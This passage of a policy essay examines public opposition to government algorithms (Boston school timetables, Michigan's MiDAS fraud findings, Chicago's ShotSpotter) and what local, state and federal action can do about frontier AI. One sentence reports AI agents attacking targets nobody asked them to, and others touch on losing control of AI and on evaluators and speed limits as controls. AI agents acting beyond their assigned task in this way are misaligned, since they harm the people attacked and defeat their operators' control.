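| Robodebt | It charged people who owed nothing | Confirmed | Who should have to prove a debt |
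| Arkansas home care | It cut care arbitrarily | Coding errors confirmed | Whether a formula should set care hours |

The confirmed predictions mostly concern systems that ran for years, while many of the unresolved ones concern systems that officials stopped early or barely used. When opposition stops a system early, it prevents any harm the system would have caused, but nobody can then learn whether the predictions were right. Auditors and journalists also tend to examine systems that people have complained about. The table therefore can't show how often opponents of public-sector AI are right.

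Evidence flatly contradicted few of the objections, but some were exaggerated. San Francisco's "killer robots" would not have chosen their own targets, and the arrest data from PredPol's field trial are evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more unequal.

Even when an objection is confirmed, stopping may not have been the right decision, because the alternative may be just as bad. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had biases of their own. Opposition can also block a useful system, and a harmful one can go ahead unopposed.

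### Boston's school start times

In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a contest to redesign the Boston public schools' bus system. Its software searched a vast number of possible timetables for the one that best met the district's goals, and made no predictions about individual students. It took about half an hour to do work that had taken staff weeks.

The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the school district's goals in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). The district wanted high schools to start later so teenagers could sleep longer, and elementary schools to finish earlier so young children got home before dark. It also wanted to spend less on buses and to share the good start times more equally among racial groups.

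These goals conflict because one bus can serve several schools only if they open at different times. Suppose a bus needs an hour for each school. If three schools open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, one bus can serve them all, but if all three open at 8:30, the district needs three buses. Moving high schools later therefore means moving other schools earlier, unless the district pays for more buses. Boston officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to control transportation costs, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017).

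The projected gains were large. Most families wanted school to start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing timetable, 39 percent of white students started then, and they were the only racial group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the new plan, about 54 percent of students in every major racial group would have started then. The district also expected to save up to $15 million.

Boston's plan changed the start times of 84 percent of schools, some by two hours or more, such as from 9:30 to 7:15. Families learned their new times on a Thursday night in December 2017. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that the Henderson School in Dorchester, which had a three-year-old in its pre-kindergarten class, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Earlier starts also meant earlier finishes, so working parents would have to pay for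 more after-school care. Some high school students would finish too late for their jobs.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 testified against the plan at a school committee meeting, where protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable about two weeks after it came out. In his letter to families, published in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he still said the schedule would support students' academic success, but admitted that it disrupted family life more than the district had intended.

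The parents' main factual claim was correct, and they didn't need an audit to prove it because the list of new times showed the disruption. Blaming the algorithm made less sense, because it had followed the district's priorities and the MIT team could have rerun it with more weight on keeping existing times. Goodman points out that this would have made the timetable less equal. The real disagreement was over how much disruption the gains were worth, a value judgment that a computer couldn't make.

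It is harder to say who lost when the plan failed. The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city, and Goodman judged from photos that most protesters were white. This suggests that privileged parents were protecting their good start times. However, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer families had less flexibility to adjust. An 8:30 start may count as a gain in the statistics but still be a problem for a parent who can't change shifts.

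The plan would probably have helped many teenagers, and much of the harm from withdrawing it fell on them. This is uncertain because the benefits were only projected and some young children might have lost sleep. A slower version might have kept part of the gain with less disruption. The district had consulted about 10,000 people, including at 17 community meetings, but had not shown families how the changes could affect their own mornings. It kept the redesigned bus network, which had close to 50 fewer routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. The MIT team kept working on the buses, according to K-12 Dive.

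### Michigan's false fraud findings

In Michigan, the harm came before the objections. In late 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $52 million system that could determine without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud. There is little sign of organized opposition before the system went live.

Michigan had good reasons to look for unemployment fraud. Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a deep recession. The state's auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years.

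Some of the false findings resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. Someone who worked in January and claimed in March could appear to have committed fraud. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had added large penalties automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

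Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits for about six months after leaving a job. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but it took his tax refund the following June anyway. In September 2015, the agency concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits and returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes his case and that of Teddy Broe, who did not protest at first. Broe told the agency that its earlier messages had never reached him, and by then penalties and interest had raised his bill to more than $8,000.

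The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from an early review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The fuller review, reported in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), produced lower figures. The agency reversed 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. That is about 44,000 reversed findings, though some people had more than one.

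In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to deceive anyone, so it would be wrong to say that 85 percent owed nothing. But the accusation was fraud, which depends on intent, and wage records don't show intent. The lower reversal rate for investigators suggests that human review helped, although they may have received different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44 percent is still very bad for fraud accusations.

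The agency changed the system in 2015, after public criticism and after claimants' lawyers had found that it could not produce evidence for its accusations. Bauserman and others sued that year. In 2022 the state's highest court ruled 4 to 3 that they could seek damages. In January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each before legal fees. In 2017 the state had separately begun refunding more than $20.8 million. But according to Carr, some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt years before the refunds.

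Staff could have exposed the problem at the start by investigating 20 of the computer's fraud findings, chosen at random, before sending the letters. At the error rate the state later found, about 17 of the 20 would have been wrong. Early opponents could have demanded this check without knowing how the software worked.

### ShotSpotter in Chicago

Chicago's dispute over ShotSpotter is harder to judge than either of these cases. ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to listen for gunfire. When several microphones pick up a bang, software calculates its location from the time and angle at which the sound reached each one. An employee of SoundThinking, the company that runs the system, then listens to the recording to rule out noises such as fireworks. If the recording sounds like a gunshot, the police send officers.

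Supporters of ShotSpotter argue that people often don't report gunfire, so a victim might lie wounded with no help on the way. A Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, found that only 12.4 percent of shooting incidents led to a 911 call about gunshots. In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for 12 police districts, using terms that Louisville, Kentucky, had already negotiated. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who has described the sensors as "walkie talkies on poles that overpolice communities without improving safety", ended the service in September 2024.

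The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) has evidence on both factual claims in his description. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts. They recorded an outcome for 41,830 and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome.

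A response that turned up no evidence was not necessarily a false alarm, since a shooter may have driven off without leaving any. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the report examined how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. The inspector general's office had itself acknowledged the gaps. The figures show that officers usually found no evidence, but they don't measure how often the software was wrong.

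The objection that ShotSpotter led to overpolicing has some support. Only 2.1 percent of alerts had a matching report of a police stop, but the inspector general's office found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter without matching any alert. In many of those it sampled, officers had referred to the number of alerts an area usually produced. These reports suggest that frequent alerts made officers more suspicious of people nearby, though they don't show how many stops would not have happened otherwise.

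Several studies support the claim that ShotSpotter did not reduce crime. The criminologist Eric Piza studied Chicago and Kansas City and found that officers learned of shootings sooner and arrived faster. WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024) reported that the research also found police seized more guns. But Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire but doesn't reduce crime* reported that gun violence did not fall in either city and that police were no more likely to solve shootings. A study of 68 large counties also found no significant effect on gun homicides.

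The system could still be useful, because a wounded person benefits from faster help even if the shooter is never caught, and a study of crime rates could easily miss that benefit. Chicago's own police figures do not settle whether the system provides it. Officers were more likely to give aid when there was both an alert and a 911 call than when there was only an alert, but people may be more likely to call when they can see that someone is hurt.

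### Chicago since the shutdown

Many supporters of ShotSpotter warned that without it, police would respond more slowly and violent crime would rise. In 2025, the first full year without the sensors, Chicago's homicides fell by about 29 percent to a 60-year low, and by about 32 percent in the neighborhoods that used to have sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026).

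The warnings of a surge were therefore wrong, but a small effect would be hard to see because murders were falling across the country. If a neighborhood's homicides fell from 100 to 68, but would have fallen to 66 with the sensors, the shutdown would have led to two more deaths and nobody could tell from the totals.

The claim about response times is more contested. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that, in areas that previously had sensors, police answered the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before it. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objected that this compared a spring and summer with a fall and winter, when there are fewer calls.

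A second Justice Project comparison addresses that objection by comparing the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of 1.26 minutes. Officers who no longer had to check alerts may have been free to answer other calls. But City Journal also pointed out that police citywide received only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without a matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls. Alerts made up a larger share of the workload in the districts with sensors, but probably not enough to explain a very large change.

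The analysis also left out calls about gunshots, where the sensors should have helped most. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, raised this objection in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. The objection is valid despite the company's commercial interest. The Justice Project's figures may show how ShotSpotter harmed other callers, but they don't measure any harm its removal did to people who were shot.

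Many Chicagoans want gunshot detection back. Before the shutdown, the city council voted 34 to 14 to require its approval for removing sensors from any ward, according to WTTW News' *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort*, but Johnson considered the order unlawful. In November 2026, more than 72 percent of voters supported a replacement in a nonbinding referendum. *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) reports about 447,000 votes in favor. Two weeks later, the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city had promised a trial in six districts but is now changing that plan, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

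The referendum shows what people want, but not whether the sensors work. It was also citywide, while the harm from a wrong decision would fall mainly on the South and West Sides. Removing the sensors would hurt gunshot victims there if the sensors bring help sooner, but if they mostly send officers to empty streets, keeping them means residents face more police suspicion and wait longer for a response to their other calls.

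### Visible systems and hidden ones

The Salamanca district put its robot on hold before it had any contact with students, and Boston's timetable never took effect. Both were stopped within weeks of a public outcry, while MiDAS and Robodebt took money from people for years. In these cases, public attention did not follow the severity of harm.

A visible machine does not guarantee a protest. Flock's cameras stood beside roads for years before most of the cancellations, and opposition grew as people learned who was searching the data. Protest seems to depend more on whether people can see that a system affects others like them. Britain's exam students could see this, but Robodebt's victims at first could not. Boston's families got the news on the same night, and some had the time and connections to organize. MiDAS, like Robodebt, notified people separately by letter, and those it notified had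 just lost their jobs.

A lack of protest is therefore poor evidence that a hidden system is safe. A public list of systems would help, as would letters telling people when software made a decision and which records it used. But a list only helps if somebody reads it, and apparently nobody read San Diego's plate reader audits.

Governments could also choose which systems to check based on what they can take away, such as money, care or freedom. A fraud detector would get more scrutiny than a robot dog, even if few people had heard of the detector. Audits cost money and can delay useful systems, but checking a small random sample before sending out penalties costs little. Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte in 2023 to replace MiDAS. The claimants' lawyers want the state to require public review of automated systems, so that people can object before the first letters go out.

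## What local opposition can and cannot do about advanced AI

In every case described so far, a public body had to buy, approve or run the system, so opponents had officials to persuade. That isn't true of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train them in private data centers and can use them internally, for example to write code and do research, before selling access to anyone. A city council votes on a model only if the city wants to buy access to it.

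### Why the earlier wins are hard to repeat

Opponents of a local system could often find out about it. Salamanca's school board put its robot contract on a public agenda, and campaigners in Los Angeles got the LASER documents by suing for public records. Records laws generally don't cover the private companies that develop advanced AI, and the public can't see a model being trained. AI companies publish reports about their models, and Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

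The companies' own employees can see the most. They are the closest equivalent to the parents and benefit recipients in the local cases, except that they earn their living from the technology. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. Insiders who speak up can also meet suspicion. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), the White House adviser suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

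Company executives decide whether to train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, whose supervisors banned the police from killing people with robots but have no vote on what either company builds. The executives also have more to lose than the San Francisco police, who had never armed a robot. A company that gives up a new model may lose customers, investors and its lead over competitors. In the local cases, officials seem to have given way fastest when they had little to lose by stopping. If companies behave the same way, protest alone is unlikely to stop a training run, though this is an inference from 18 cases.

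The harm may also reach people who never chose to use the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists dangers including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and losing control of AI systems. Ball says he was partly persuaded by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Banning a model from city hall does not protect a town from a criminal who uses that model to attack its water supply. Flock's cameras also exposed residents to surveillance by officers in other states, but a city could end this by removing its cameras.

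Local systems are easier to undo than advanced AI. San Diego could cut off nearly all its officers' access to the plate readers within a day, and Australia could refund the money it had taken through Robodebt. An AI company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with a copy can keep using it. Some of the feared harms, such as deaths from a biological weapon, are also permanent. Robodebt's opponents won after the scheme had run for more than four years, and waiting that long for proof of harm would be much more dangerous with a model that can't be recalled.

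Competitors also matter more with advanced AI. When Tempe shut off its plate readers, its residents benefited regardless of what other cities did. An AI company that stops alone achieves much less. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and pauses for a year. The second company reaches the same point after three months, so the pause delays further progress by three months rather than twelve.

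The employees who signed the July letter pointed out that countries face the same pressure. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), although he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

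### What public buyers can demand

Flock depends heavily on police customers, so local decisions could hurt it. In the year of the mass cancellations, it tightened its data rules and cut more than a quarter of its staff. Frontier AI companies are less exposed to local decisions because they sell mostly to businesses and individuals. A city that spends $200,000 a year with a company whose annual revenue is $20 billion would provide $1 of every $100,000 the company takes in.

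Public buyers could have more influence if they acted together. If a state and its largest cities all refused to buy from developers that withhold the results of outside tests, some developers might publish them. But such a rule would affect only companies that want the contracts, and it would be hard to apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. Also, cities often get AI as a feature of software they already have, so staff may not know whose model they are using.

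### State laws and federal preemption

States can regulate AI companies directly. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject.

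Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. The main attempts so far have come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

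The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. But states may still change their laws under pressure. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, the state replaced it in May, before any court had ruled, though it is unclear how much the lawsuits influenced that decision. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

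The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter rules for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate organizations that use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. San Francisco's ban on police face searches would probably survive because it restricts a user rather than a developer.

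Congress may preserve more state power than that. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By November, Trahan wanted the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", which would leave any stronger state law in force.

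Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but that the White House may resist an AI bill. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

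The case for national rules is reasonable. A company can train a model in one state and sell it in all fifty, and one well-staffed federal regulator would probably understand the technology better than fifty small ones. But this is a weak reason to override state laws before Congress has put anything comparable in their place.

### Data center refusals in 2026

Data centers are the part of frontier AI that local governments can most easily refuse. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips, and the buildings that house them need land, power, water and usually local permits. Residents can see the site and bear some of the burden, and a council or county board often has to vote on the project.

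In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data center projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The second quarter added 45 projects worth $68 billion, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports. By then the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026).

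Maine came within one House vote of a statewide data center ban. New York later began the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. Other states have hesitated to follow, but by August most had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you*. Some governments now restrict data centers before any developer has proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

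These totals call for some caution. Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs and sells reports on the political risks to data centers, so it benefits if those risks look large. Its totals also combine blocked and delayed projects. If a county rejects one $2 billion project and postpones another $2 billion project for two months, each adds $2 billion to the total. A project that opponents delay for two quarters might also count twice.

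Nobody appears to have measured whether the refusals slowed AI development or moved it elsewhere. A developer that loses in one county can try the next, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have begun to fight back with some success. But if enough counties refuse, sites will become scarcer and more expensive. To measure the effect, researchers would have to check whether each blocked project was built somewhere else, how long the delay was, and whether AI companies had less computing power in the meantime.

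AI progress did not visibly slow in 2026. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. But this is weak evidence that the refusals had no effect, because a large data center can take years to build. Even if approved, a project that a county blocked in February could hardly have contributed to a model released in August.

Blocking data centers is also an imprecise way to make AI safer. Much of the opposition concerns energy, water, land use and electricity bills. A developer could meet those objections by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, but this would not make its models safer. A shortage of computing power would hold back safety research and medical uses too.

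The refusals may have had more influence on politics. TechRadar reports that 59 percent of Americans oppose an AI data center in their community, and one expert told Stanton that the midterm elections showed voters were "unhappy about AI". Members of Congress may respond to such voters even if the voters' main complaint is electricity bills.

### Proposals to test and slow frontier AI

The employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of taking more time, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

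In September Amodei called for companies to slow down, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

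Australia's ombudsman cleared Robodebt after relying on information from the department under investigation. Evaluators embedded in a company could avoid this mistake because they can look for themselves and are harder to mislead, although the company could still limit what they publish.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column, describes a speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and says the government could block training or releases. A company that needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one can produce about three a year. If it had to wait 90 days before starting each one, it would produce fewer than two. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

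Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies want to block new competitors. Writing in the left-leaning New Republic before the November essay, Noah supported regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

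Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review. That may understate support within the industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford audits and delays more easily than a start-up. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and he says that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted rules that suited it would probably ask for the opposite. Whether outside testing would work also doesn't depend on his motives.

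Mowshowitz instead objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, a few months of testing between models may be enough. If some dangers have no known solution, testing could reveal a problem that nobody can fix in 90 days, and the law would then depend on the government's willingness to keep saying no.

The local cases suggest that a government with the power to stop a system won't necessarily use it. Australia's ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time but defended it for years. San Diego's council, by contrast, had to review its license plate readers every year. A law that required a regulator to approve each very large training run in advance might therefore work better than one that merely let the government intervene. This inference rests on a few cases that differ greatly from frontier AI. Advance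 approval would also delay safe models, and reviews can become a formality.

### Citizens' assemblies and public registers

Outside testing would give the public more information but no say in decisions. A citizens' assembly is one proposal for involving ordinary people. Residents chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population hear from experts over several meetings and then make recommendations. Ireland used an assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and in 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI.

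Choosing assembly members by lottery avoids one problem with public hearings like Milwaukee's on facial recognition, which mostly attract people who already feel strongly. Members also have time to learn about the subject. However, the organizers choose the question and the experts, and the government can ignore the answer. Amsterdam continued with Smart Check for 20 months after its Participation Council asked it to stop.

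Slowness is another problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. An assembly that meets for six months could be judging a model that companies have already replaced. It would be better suited to longer-lasting questions, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical progress.

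A complete public register of government AI would let residents find a system before it harmed them, and it would let researchers compare the systems that governments stopped with those they kept. But agencies can leave systems out, as many Dutch authorities have done with the Dutch Algorithm Register, and a register of government AI doesn't cover models that companies train and use internally.

### How much local refusal is worth

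Supporters can argue that local opposition works as an early warning. Australians comparing their debts online exposed Robodebt's errors almost three years before the government conceded in court. Opposition can also teach people how to govern technology. San Diego's fight over streetlight cameras in 2020 led to the ordinance that later gave the council its yearly vote on plate readers. James and colleagues see refusal as a way to open up alternatives, not as an end point. In Amsterdam, for instance, one critic of fraud scoring asked why the city didn't use an algorithm to find people who were missing out on welfare.

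There are also strong reasons not to rely on local opposition. Protection depends on where people live. Columbia dropped its Flock cameras, for example, while Oklahoma City kept them. Officials can get around a refusal, as San Francisco's police did when they asked other agencies to run face searches. Public attention is a poor guide to danger, as the contrast between Salamanca's robot and Michigan's fraud software showed. A cancellation doesn't always mean that opponents had spotted a danger. Chappidi and Singh found that organizations also abandon AI systems for reasons such as cost and poor data.

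Residents have particular difficulty judging technical risk. A parent can see that a 7:15 school start won't work for the family, but finding out whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialist tests, some of which are too dangerous to publish in full. Experts also make mistakes. Amsterdam's data protection officer and the city's consultants approved Smart Check, while the welfare recipients on the Participation Council opposed it, and it then failed its live trial.

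Residents can reasonably demand independent testing and help decide what level of risk is acceptable, without running the tests themselves. A city can currently insist on such testing for the AI it buys. For a model that a company trains and uses internally, residents have to take the demand to a state legislature or Congress.
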